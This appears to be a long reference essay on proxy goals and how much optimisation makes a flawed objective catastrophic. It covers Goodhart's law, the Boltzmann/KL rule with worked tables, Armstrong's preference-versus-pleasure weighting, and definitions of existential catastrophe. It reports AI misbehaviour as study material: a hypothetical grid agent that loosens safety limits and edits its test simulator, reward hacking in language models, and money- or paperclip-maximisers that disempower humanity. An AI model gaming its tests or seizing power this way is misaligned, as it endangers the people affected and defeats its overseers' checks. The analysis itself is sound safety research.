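# Tolerable outcomes from AI systems and the line where optimisation becomes catastrophic

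## Goals, proxies and optimisation power

Developers build an AI system to pursue a goal, such as winning a game or earning a score meant to measure good work. The goal they give it is rarely the one they intended. Human wishes are too complicated to write out in full, and a score learned from examples is only as good as the examples. When does a slightly wrong goal lead to disaster rather than just a worse result?

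Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most published cases of reward hacking (behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designers meant) are benign, and that designers can usually patch the score once they notice the problem. But they also describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent can reduce the number of outages by loosening the limits, and keep passing the tests by altering the simulator. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

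### The terms

An *outcome* is whatever the system's choices bring about, from one answer to one question to the whole future of a power grid. The *true value* of an outcome is a number for how good it is by the standards of the people concerned. Nobody has such a number for most outcomes, and the people concerned may well disagree about it, but assuming it exists lets us state exactly what goes wrong. The *proxy* is the imperfect substitute for true value that the system pursues. For the grid, the proxy is the outage count together with the test results.

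*Optimisation power* is how strongly a system shifts probability towards the outcomes its goal ranks highest. A system with none leaves the probabilities unchanged, while one with a great deal brings about the top-ranked outcome even if it was very unlikely beforehand. Two systems with the same flawed proxy can differ only in optimisation power, and that difference can determine whether the flaw ever matters.

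*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models. Early in training, a high proxy score correlates with real quality. Further training pushes the model towards unfamiliar kinds of output, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

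*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case of Goodhart's law in legal reasoning models. Training shifted every surface feature that the proxy rewarded, including citations and legal jargon, in the intended direction. Over roughly 15,000 scored outputs, the proxy rose from -0.5 to +1.7, while a separate measure of true reward stayed flat near zero. Goodhart's law can therefore hold without catastrophe, since it concerns whether a proxy stops tracking the true value, not how far the true value then falls.

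### A number for optimisation power

To ask how much power is too much, one needs a way to put a number on it. A common choice is the *Boltzmann rule*. Start with a probability for every outcome, describing what the system would do before any optimisation. Multiply each probability by e^(k × proxy score), where e is about 2.718, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = starting probability × e^(k × proxy score) ÷ (the sum of these products over all outcomes)

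The number k is the optimisation power. At k = 0 every multiplier is 1, so the probabilities don't change. As k grows, the odds between two outcomes shift according to the difference in their scores. If one outcome scores 0.1 higher than another, the odds in its favour are multiplied by e^(0.1k), which is about 2.7 at k = 10 and about 22,000 at k = 100. As k approaches infinity, the probability of the top-scoring outcome approaches 1, however small it was at the start.

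The rule has a better claim than convenience, because it is the exact answer to a problem that AI developers set themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices as a score. Developers then adjust the chatbot to raise that score without straying far from the original model. The penalty for straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. The developers' objective is then

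expected proxy score − (1/k) × KL divergence from the starting distribution

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that the Boltzmann distribution is the unique best solution. For any candidate distribution, the objective equals a constant that is the same for every candidate, minus (1/k) times the KL divergence between the candidate and the Boltzmann distribution. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so only the Boltzmann distribution maximises the objective.

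Physicists, control theorists and machine-learning researchers have each arrived at this formula, and Dymetman considers language-model fine-tuning a late and largely independent rediscovery. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as updating a starting belief, the original model, on evidence, the score. On that reading, a large k gives the evidence great weight, which is a good policy only if the evidence is sound.

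*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many training algorithms in use only approximate the objective above, so a real chatbot follows the rule only roughly. The size of k is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score and halving k gives the same distribution.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser more broadly, as any rule that leaves the starting distribution unchanged at zero power, never lowers the expected proxy score as power grows, and drives that score towards its maximum in the limit. The Boltzmann rule meets this definition, and so does a rule that jumps straight to the top-scoring outcome at any power above zero. Such rules can produce very different distributions at intermediate levels of power.

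### Three answers to one question

The economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. A language model can give three answers to a prompt, each with a true acceptability, meaning the probability that it is good enough to show a user. The proxy is weighted 60% on acceptability and 40% on a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, that human raters happened to reward but that has no bearing on acceptability.

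| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The hack is the worst answer, but it has a slightly higher proxy score than any other. It is rare, so it hardly appears when the proxy is tested on the model's ordinary output. Gans notes that proxy and acceptability vary together at the start, and the correlation calculated from his numbers is 0.88, which most people would consider good enough.

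Gans gives the expected acceptability as 0.743 with no optimisation and 0.4 in the limit. The other figures below were calculated for this report by applying the Boltzmann rule to his numbers.

| k | Probability of good | Probability of fair | Probability of hack | Expected proxy score | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.82 |
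| 30 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| limit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Acceptability rises, peaks at about 0.86 near k = 29, and then falls. The reason lies in the gaps between the scores. The good answer beats the fair one by 0.14 and trails the hack by only 0.02, so optimisation acts on the first gap seven times as fast. By k = 30 it has cut the odds of the fair answer against the good one by a factor of about 67, and nearly all of the lost probability has gone to the good answer. Here the flawed proxy does just what its designers hoped. After that only the contest between the good answer and the hack is left. The hack starts out 24.5 times less likely, but its odds keep growing by a factor of e^(0.02k), and it draws level near k = 160. (General conditions for this kind of rise and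 fall come later, under "How much optimisation a flawed goal can bear".)

From k = 30 to the limit, the expected proxy score rises by about 0.02 while expected acceptability falls by more than half, so anyone watching only the proxy would notice nothing wrong.

### Where the line falls

Which values of k are catastrophic depends on the floor, the level of true value below which people would count the result as a disaster. Here the floor applies to expected acceptability. With a floor of 0.7, optimisation becomes catastrophic near k = 140, and with a floor of 0.5, near k = 229. With a floor of 0.4, the result would be tolerable however strongly this proxy was optimised. With a floor of 0.8, even the untouched model fails and only values of k between roughly 6 and 91 pass, so too little optimisation can also produce an unacceptable result.

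Another possible standard is that the system should at least do better than no optimisation. By that standard, the line is near k = 121, where expected acceptability falls back to its starting value of 0.743.

A floor on the average allows individual answers to fall below it. At k = 140, no answer has the expected value of 0.7; users get the good answer about six times in ten and the hack about four times in ten. Even at k = 30, where the average is close to its highest, the hack is more than three times as likely as it was at the start. That increase is acceptable given the better average if the hack is a clumsy paragraph, but if it is a lethal dosage, the floor should apply to each answer, and the same probabilities look much worse. Definitions of catastrophe differ on points like this, which the section "Outcomes outside the range: money, paperclips and extinction" discusses.

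Where the line falls also depends on how one measures optimisation power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* to find the share of all possible outcomes that a system's goal ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. A smaller share means more power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews several related measures, each of which starts from a default distribution. We can apply this approach to the three answers by using their starting probabilities and counting in bits, where each bit halves the share. The good answer and the hack, which the proxy ranks higher, together make up 51% of the starting distribution, so reaching the good answer takes just under one bit. The hack alone makes up 2%, so reaching it takes about 5.6 bits. By this measure, the benefit of optimising this proxy comes within the first bit, and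 most of the scale lies beyond it.

The hack's rarity gives limited protection. If its starting probability is ten times lower, 0.002 instead of 0.02, the line for a floor of 0.7 moves from about k = 140 to about k = 256. Each further tenfold reduction adds roughly another 115, so a system whose power keeps growing will still eventually reach the line.

A tiny change in the scores would remove the problem. If the hack's proxy score were 0.61 instead of 0.64, the good answer would rank first, and more optimisation would move expected acceptability towards 0.9. At very high power, expected acceptability depends almost entirely on which outcome the proxy ranks first and hardly at all on the proxy's average accuracy. Testing a proxy on typical outputs can therefore miss the problem, because the top-ranked outcome may never appear in the tests.

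The line between a tolerable result and a catastrophic one depends on two choices, the floor and the optimisation power. The floor is a judgement about what people could live with. Developers partly control the power, and Gans suggests that those who cannot avoid training on a doubtful proxy should keep the penalty for straying large, which means keeping k small. They may lose that control, since Cross and colleagues expect k to rise as systems become more capable. The rest of this reference examines the floor first, then the power.

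## Why very different outcomes can all be tolerable

Tolerable outcomes all meet a minimum standard that catastrophic ones don't, but they need not otherwise resemble each other. Developers have to get an AI system's goal almost exactly right if very few possible futures meet that standard, but a rough version of the goal may be enough if a wide range of futures do.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI-safety researcher, argued in August 2019 that the range is wide. He imagined an AI that maximises

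U(q) = q × (preference satisfaction) + (1 − q) × (pleasure)

Preference satisfaction measures how much people get what they want, pleasure measures how good they feel, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. The AI brings about the highest-scoring outcome, so its optimisation power is at its limit and only the weight is uncertain.

At q = 5%, Armstrong expected people to be generally happy, and to get what they want as long as it doesn't make them unhappy. At q = 95%, he expected them to get anything they want that doesn't cause them great misery. Over the whole future of the universe, these could be very different worlds, but he thought none of the outcomes from 5% to 95% was really that bad.

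Armstrong's test is whether people would risk the survival of the universe to move q around within that range. Most people would have a favourite value of q, but few would take that risk. This gives the minimum standard for a tolerable outcome in this section, which is that people would rather keep it than run a grave risk of extinction for a better one. Armstrong added that all these outcomes are clearly better than the result of maximising a random goal, which is a much lower bar.

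Armstrong saw danger only when q is close to 0 or 1. Near 0, people are happy but their wishes no longer affect anything. Near 1, they might get everything they choose and be miserable all the time. Most people want to feel good, which gives some protection, but Armstrong noted that a person can be miserable and still unwilling to choose otherwise, as in some forms of depression.

He also noted that the choice of q would hardly matter if people could take an effective happiness pill and go on pursuing everything else they want, because the AI could then maximise both goods at once. His argument instead concerns cases where more of one good means less of the other.

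### Adequate rather than exact

Armstrong's interest in a wide range came from a larger project. Two months earlier he had published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a utility function for an AI to maximise, meaning a rule that gives every possible world a number. The procedure would collect what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their heads between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. It would do this partly through short hypothetical questions, and then group similar preferences. It would extend each group to cover all possible worlds, weight it by how strongly the person holds it, and add up the results. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights.

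Many of these steps involve a choice that nobody can prove correct, including how to group the preferences and how to compare their strength. The weight q represents all these choices in simplified form. Different choices give different utility functions and, once a powerful AI maximises them, different futures. Armstrong hoped the choices wouldn't matter much. He aimed for an adequate function rather than an elegant one, because a search for elegance might sacrifice preferences people really have.

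He expected an adequate result for two main reasons. First, a procedure that includes all of a person's preferences also includes their preferences against disasters. If wishes about autonomy, pain and personal growth somehow combined into a goal of killing everyone, a strong wish not to kill everyone would counteract it. Second, an AI that can only approximate the function should still recognise outcomes that hardly anyone wants. It might consider ending all meaningful human contact because relationships are sometimes painful, but people can easily see that hardly anyone wants total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI should see it too.

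One commenter pointed out that if a separate procedure produces the utility function and hands it to the AI, the AI's intelligence can't repair the procedure's mistakes. Armstrong replied that the AI would receive a definition of the ideal function and valid ways of approximating it. That addresses errors in the approximation, but not in the definition. He agreed that both points needed more research, and he put the chance of reaching safe AI by this route at a little over 10%.

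### What a weight of 5% could cost

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to the range. If a q close enough to 0 is a disaster, why isn't 5% close enough? If moving q from 100% to 5% halves preference satisfaction, and preference satisfaction turns out to be what matters, the loss would be equivalent to a 50% risk of losing everything.

The equivalence comes from expected utility, the standard way of comparing gambles. If extinction has a value of 0 and the best future has a value of 1, a guaranteed future worth 0.5 has the same expected value as a coin toss between the two, though few people would call that coin toss adequate.

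Armstrong answered that there is no true value of q. People care about both goods, their preferences are vague and partly contradictory, and they can judge a particular q only by other things that people care about. He ruled out the extreme values of q because people usually mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, and because an AI that maximises one preference tends to push everything else to extremes. He saw no reason to follow a formal theory that concluded one extreme was correct, since that would mean rejecting the preferences people actually have. He conceded that his argument was still handwavy and that even 5% might not mean much. He cared that every preference should have some real influence on the future.

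This reply addresses the idea that one of the two goods might be the correct one, but not the gamble, which is Armstrong's own test. A person who cares almost entirely about getting what they want, and who would get only half of it at q = 5%, has a reason to gamble whether or not their priorities are correct. The strength of that reason depends largely on how far preference satisfaction would fall, and Wei Dai's factor of two was only an example.

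### How soon each good saturates

A small model, with arithmetic done for this report, gives a rough answer. An AI spends a share x of one unit of some resource on preferences and the rest on pleasure. Each good scores from 0, with none of the resource, to 1, with all of it. The table compares three assumptions about how a good's score depends on its share. The last column requires both goods to reach at least half of their maximum, which is a stricter floor than Armstrong's.

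| Returns to a share x | Share spent on preferences at q = 5% | Preference satisfaction at q = 5% | Pleasure at q = 5% | Values of q that keep both goods at half or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 0% | 0% | 100% | Only a tie at exactly 50% |
| Square root: √x | 0.3% | 5% | 99.9% | 37% to 63% |
| Fast-saturating: 1 − e^(−10x) | 35% | 97% | 99.8% | 0.02% to 99.98% |

With linear returns and q = 5%, resources spent on pleasure always add 19 times as much to the total as the same amount spent on preferences, so preferences get nothing and the outcome is no better than at q = 0. Across Armstrong's whole range, all resources go to pleasure when q is below 50% and to preferences when it is above 50%, with a tie at exactly 50%.

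With square-root returns, the first resources spent on each good add the most value, so the AI never neglects either good completely. It stops shifting resources when a little more would add equal value to either good, which happens when x/(1 − x) = (q/(1 − q))². At q = 5% that ratio is 1/361, so preferences get about 0.3% of the resource and reach about 5% of their maximum. This is very different from the future Armstrong described.

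With fast-saturating returns, a tenth of the resource brings a good to 63% of its maximum, and half brings it to 99%. The AI therefore soon reaches a point where spending more on pleasure adds little. If x is the share spent on preferences, the balance point is where 10 − 20x = ln 19, or x = 0.35, which brings preferences to 97% of their maximum.

The width of the tolerable range therefore depends on how soon each good saturates. The same results can be expressed as versions of Armstrong's gamble. To maximise expected utility, someone who cares only about preferences and lives in the q = 5% future should accept up to a 95% risk of extinction for a chance to move to q = 100% if returns follow a square root, and up to 3% if returns saturate fast. For someone who values the two goods equally and would like q = 50%, the limits are about 26% and 1%. Even a 1% risk to the survival of the universe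 is large, so someone maximising expected utility would take bigger gambles than Armstrong thought people would.

Later that year, Armstrong (2019) made a similar point about diminishing returns in *When Goodharting is optimal*. He described a robot that earns a reward for each turn it spends on one of two squares, but doesn't know which, and gives the left square a probability of 50.1%. If rewards are linear, so that each turn on the rewarded square earns the same amount, its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. If each further turn on the same square earns less, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares, even when the decline is very slow. Armstrong argued that people find the one-sided policy alarming because their own values aren't linear, so they consider a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun worse than one with both.

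This suggests that the linear row is a poor model of what people want. Someone who valued both goods linearly and equally would be as content with all pleasure and no satisfied preferences as with an even split, and hardly anyone is.

Armstrong also described the problem in terms of the Pareto boundary, the curve of outcomes where one good can't improve without the other getting worse. He expected small errors in the weights to have small effects when this curve is rounded and large effects when it is flat. In the resource model, linear returns give a straight line and square-root returns give an exact quarter circle. Even on the quarter circle, preferences reach only 5% of their maximum at q = 5%. A rounded curve protects against small errors when the weights are roughly equal, but not when one weight is near zero. Fast saturation pushes the curve close to a square corner, and the happiness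 pill would make the corner exact.

An AI would have to learn these curves from people. A commenter on the same post thought that the shape of diminishing returns would be hard to infer, and that averaging the candidate curves would favour those that diminished most slowly. Armstrong suggested rescaling the candidates so that those don't dominate the average just because their values are larger. This would still leave the right shape uncertain.

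His exchange with Wei Dai contains another possible remedy, which is to replace the weighted sum with a *smooth minimum*. An ordinary minimum scores an outcome by whichever preference fares worst in it, so an AI maximising it always works on the one furthest behind. A smooth minimum does nearly the same but gives the others some influence. One version for the two goods is

−(1/s) × ln( q × e^(−s × preference satisfaction) + (1 − q) × e^(−s × pleasure) )

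where a larger s makes the worst-off good count for more. With linear returns, q = 5% and s = 10, the best split gives preferences 35% of the resource instead of nothing. This is the same split as in the fast-saturating row, because the two calculations balance the same exponentials. A smooth minimum can therefore make an AI share resources between goods that never saturate, but it can't make a small share go further: with linear returns, 35% of the resource still buys only 35% of the maximum. And somebody has to choose s. At s = 2, preferences get nothing again.

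### The scale behind the weights

John Wentworth, another AI-safety researcher, raised a different problem. Adding two utilities requires a common scale, but the numbers in a utility function have no natural unit. Multiplying them all by 1,000 doesn't change how the function ranks outcomes or gambles. But if someone multiplies only the pleasure numbers by 1,000 before adding, a q of 5% acts like 0.005% and a q of 95% acts like 1.9%. Armstrong's whole range would then be close to the end he warned about. The resource model avoids this problem by scoring each good from 0 to 1, although that scale is also a choice.

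Armstrong had already worked on common scales with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes several. The min–max method rescales every utility function so that the gap between the worst and best results an agent could bring about is 1. The mean–max method instead uses the gap between a random policy and the best one, and other methods use the spread of results across policies. Armstrong liked mean–max most, but found no method clearly better in every way. Min–max, which he considered the crudest, had the best formal properties. For instance, it was the only one that never changed when he added an exact copy of an existing option.

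*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets these methods as prices. For min–max, the unit is what an agent would pay to stop its worst enemy from making all the decisions. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (September 2019), Armstrong still found mean–max intuitive but doubted that a "random policy" was well defined.

The choice of scale can reverse the answer to Armstrong's test. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares two options for someone unsure which of several utilitarian theories is right. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of a happy, free and fairly modest future, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If every theory counts the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally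 large, the cautious option wins easily and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If the theories have equal variance instead, the cautious option wins narrowly. If the scale comes from matching pairs of theories on points where they seem to agree, the ambitious option wins by a wide margin.

### Would people with conflicting values accept the same range?

The argument so far has mostly concerned people who want some of each good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who value only pleasure and people who value preference satisfaction mostly agree today about how to help others, because money, health and education serve both. A very advanced civilisation could separate pleasure from preference satisfaction. It could fill the future with blissful beings that have no autonomy and never grow, or with beings whose every wish comes true but who feel very little. Either future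 could be nearly ideal on one view and nearly worthless on the other.

They call a moral view *easygoing* if many futures come close to the best one by its standards, and *fussy* if few do. Like Wei Dai, they measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles that risk extinction. They consider views on which value is linear in resources very fussy. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a linear view ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed paradise confined to our solar system. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. The main exception puts a low cap on how much good humanity can add, and lets good things cancel bad ones before applying the cap. They find it implausible because a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-ideal one.

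Their standard is more demanding than Armstrong's, since it requires at least half the value of the best feasible future. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, one comment warns against treating a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score no higher. Anyone who values that guaranteed paradise less than a 0.001% chance of something better has to count it as intolerable by Armstrong's test, so the two standards can disagree only for people who refuse the gamble. Most people would surely refuse, which suggests either that their values saturate or that they don't judge gambles by expected utility.

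People can often share a future when some need fewer resources than others to get most of what they value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a group that wants a common-sense utopia and a smaller group that wants the greatest total wellbeing. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies, both get close to the best they could hope for.

The resource model gives the same result if the easily satisfied side needs very little of the resource. Suppose pleasure has linear returns and preferences saturate a hundred times faster than before, as 1 − e^(−1000x). At q = 5%, the AI uses 0.4% of the resource for preferences, which brings them to 98% of their maximum and barely reduces pleasure. With the original rate of 10, preferences get nothing, because even the first bit of resource adds more to the weighted total when used for pleasure.

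Some wishes can't be met by dividing up resources, however many there are. Forethought mentions people who might want more galactic art installations than their rivals have, and two rivals can't both have more than the other. *Combining individual preference utility functions* observes that many preferences concern how other people behave, such as wanting them to adopt a religion. Someone with that wish won't be satisfied by having their own galaxy if people elsewhere don't adopt the religion.

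The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that competing groups, such as deep ecologists and animal welfarists, may still gain from a deal. Whether an AI maximising a weighted sum of reward functions would find the deal depends on how much the compromise is worth under each function. Armstrong gave his robot an extra square worth 0.7 under the more likely reward function and 0.5 under the other, and the best policy was to go there and stay. When he replaced it with a square worth 1.5 under the more likely function and −0.1 under the other, the best policy was to go to that square, even though this scored lower under the less likely function than doing nothing.

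He expected results like this when values are directly opposed. His example contrasted a wish for more flourishing lives with negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering counts. Every extra life brings some risk of suffering, so there may be no value of q that both sides would accept.

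## Outcomes outside the range: money, paperclips and extinction

Armstrong's test for a tolerable outcome depends on what people would gamble, which varies with their values. Other tests don't depend on appetite for risk. Philosophers usually compare an outcome with the best future humanity could achieve. One can also compare it with the world as it is now, or count deaths and money lost, as legislators do. A universe of paperclips fails all three of these tests, but their results differ for futures in which humans survive without power, hand the world over to AI systems, or live safely but achieve little of what they could have.

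### A share of what was possible

Researchers who study existential risk, a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, judge outcomes against humanity's potential. Bostrom's 2013 definition covers risks that could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically destroy its potential to develop in desirable ways. An existential catastrophe is an event that does either. Bostrom calls any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe an "OK outcome", and his rule of thumb for doing impartial good, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome. The rule doesn't distinguish between a badly flawed future and a nearly perfect one if both are OK.

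A scenario in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) shows why Bostrom's definition should cover more than extinction. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The regime has done most of the damage by then, so Bostrom's definition rightly places the catastrophe at the point when the regime takes over.

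Cotton-Barratt and Ord then give humanity a slight chance of escaping the regime. If people do escape, the loss of potential was not permanent, so it seems odd to call the regime an existential catastrophe. Yet entering it was the kind of event people should try to prevent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

Suppose the future is worth 100 units in expectation, and the regime leaves a 5% chance of escaping with those prospects intact. Expected value falls to 5, so entering the regime is a catastrophe whether or not people later escape. If the chance of escape disappears, expected value falls to 0, which counts as a second catastrophe. If people escape, it rises from 5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a large gain like this an existential eucatastrophe, and suggest that the origin of life may have been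 one.

Because each loss is measured as a fraction of what is left, the second event counts as a catastrophe even though it removes only 5 units. Oddly, an event that cut the original 100 to 90 would remove twice as much and probably wouldn't count as one.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves suggests that, on the best understanding of "potential", this is equivalent to a loss of expected value, though she says her argument isn't watertight. To calculate the loss, she proposes "imaging", which moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar world where the event happens. This separates an event's effects from the evidence it provides. For example, finding the ruins of an alien civilisation might make people expect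 less of their own future without harming it.

All these definitions depend on a view of what makes a future valuable. *Democratising Risk* objects that the most popular ones, including those based on expected value, are "techno-utopian", because they treat a failure to realise vast potential value as a catastrophe in itself. Someone who doesn't share that vision has little reason to accept the floor these definitions set.

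### The world as it is

A floor at the present world needs no picture of the best future. An outcome passes if it is at least as good as what people have now. (Its formal relative, which compares a capable system with one that does nothing, comes later, under "When a capable system does worse than one that does nothing".)

But people disagree about how good the present world is. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Someone who judged the present world bad on balance would have to count extinction as tolerable. Many religious people think most of the world follows the wrong faith, opponents of abortion object to the more than 70 million abortions performed each year, and cosmopolitans point to the millions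 of children who die of easily preventable diseases. For any of them, keeping the world as it is for a billion years would preserve a moral catastrophe.

The definition of the floor must also include how long the outcome has to last. An AI system that gave everyone a wonderful year and then killed them would pass a test that covered only that year. A sensible test covers the whole future, but then someone has to decide how long the present world would otherwise have lasted.

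### Deaths and damage

Laws and company policies need something that a court or a safety team can check, so they count casualties and money.

| Text | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
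| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

Harm has to reach the threshold in only one column to qualify. New York originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, then amended it in 2026 to match California's. Both states count only harm from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's thresholds are far higher, and the company uses them to decide which capabilities to track and guard against.

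Taken literally, California's two limits equate one casualty with $20 million. Neither state distinguishes 51 deaths from the end of humanity, and neither subtracts harm from benefit, so a model that saved a million lives but caused 60 deaths in one incident would still exceed the limit. That makes sense for a rule about when developers owe the public precautions and reports, but the limits are a poor measure of how well the future goes overall. A world war fought with conventional weapons would exceed every limit in the table many times over, yet humanity could still recover and have a very good future.

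### A universe optimised for money

Suppose a developer tells a powerful AI system to make as much money as possible and scores it by an account balance. At first the system might behave like a successful company and sell people things they want. The balance then tracks something of value, because money is a claim on goods and services. But that claim has value only while there are people who want to buy things and others willing to sell them.

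The system's score depends only on its recorded balance. Once it can alter the ledger, or control the institution that issues the currency, it can increase that balance without customers. It would then score higher by using energy to store and protect a larger number than by using it to keep people alive. In the limit, the balance is enormous and no people survive.

Rewarding real purchasing power would fix part of this, since goods would have to exist. But the system could be the only buyer, so there might be no one to enjoy them.

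Companies often cause harm in pursuing profit, but most people can live with the result. Customers can refuse to buy, rivals can offer something better, workers can leave, and courts can impose fines or close a business down. The people in charge also usually want things besides money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that he would like more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

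The profit goal itself contains none of these limits. The external ones work because even a large company is weaker than the society around it, so its optimisation power stays low. A company that could defeat any court and no longer needed customers or workers would escape all of the external limits at once.

People could also approach this outcome without a misaligned AI. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that some might want to amass cosmic resources the way collectors amass stamps. Others might want to be richer than everyone else. If only one person has that wish, more wealth adds nothing once they are the richest, but if many people have it, each has a reason to keep accumulating.

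### A universe of paperclips

In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips or the means of making them. A few paperclips are useful, but beyond that their number has almost no connection to anything people want. An account balance can be a good proxy for human welfare over a wide range before it fails, whereas paperclips were never a plausible one. At the limit of optimisation, however, maximising either would produce a universe that lacks nearly everything people care about.

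The paperclip maker may itself count as Earth-originating intelligent life. If it does, the outcome fits only the second half of Bostrom's definition, the destruction of the potential for desirable development. Judging the outcome by expected value leads to the same conclusion and doesn't require deciding whether the machine is alive.

In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one commenter points out that a paperclip maker could expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy civilisations elsewhere in the universe before they had a chance to prosper. An asteroid that killed everyone on Earth would not harm them. A floor that counts only humanity's future scores both outcomes at about zero, even though the paperclip maker could do far more harm.

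### Extinction as a goal or a by-product

Some goals lead directly to extinction. If an AI system is told only to minimise human suffering, a world without humans fully meets that goal.

In other cases, the system's goal does not include anyone's death, but people die because of how the system pursues it. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system has the admirable goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials.

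Many writers expect by-products like this because power helps with almost any goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but thinks the conclusion needs much more, namely AI systems that would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but wouldn't disempower anyone. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to lead to disempowerment. In *catastrophic underweighting*, a system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

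Svarc makes a similar point in *Defending Alignment*. A father needs some resources and power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. Svarc also notes that nation states favour their own citizens and come into conflict with other people, but this alone doesn't prove that a powerful state will destroy humanity. Anyone who predicts this also has to explain how it would happen.

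When a system's goal never saturates, rapid swamping can lead it to disempower humans despite a large penalty for doing so. Suppose a system values each paperclip equally and considers human disempowerment as bad as losing a trillion paperclips. It will leave people alone while taking power would gain it fewer than a trillion paperclips, and disempower them once it would gain more. Raising the penalty a thousandfold only raises the level of capability at which this happens. If the value of further paperclips levels off, a large enough penalty can prevent this at any level of capability.

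Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would have such crude goals. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he suggested giving everyone tumours, it refused and explained why. This is good evidence against the fear that an AI system would harm people because it misunderstood an instruction. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do after training that strongly rewarded a flawed score, because a system can know that an action is wrong and still choose it.

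### Humans alive but without power

A misaligned AI might keep some humans alive, as humans protect giant pandas. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts this as an existential catastrophe if the rest of the AI's future has almost no value. Svarc reports a broader definition from Cappelen and colleagues, in which AI "destroys humanity" if it leads to extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny.

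By that definition, powerlessness alone may be enough, even if people are comfortable. But Svarc notes that Cappelen and colleagues also mention AIs that take over world government and "otherwise leave humans to flourish". Whether those people still control their destiny depends on how much control the phrase requires. Most people today have little influence over who governs the world, and if an AI government gave them better health and more free time, many would probably prefer it to what they have now.

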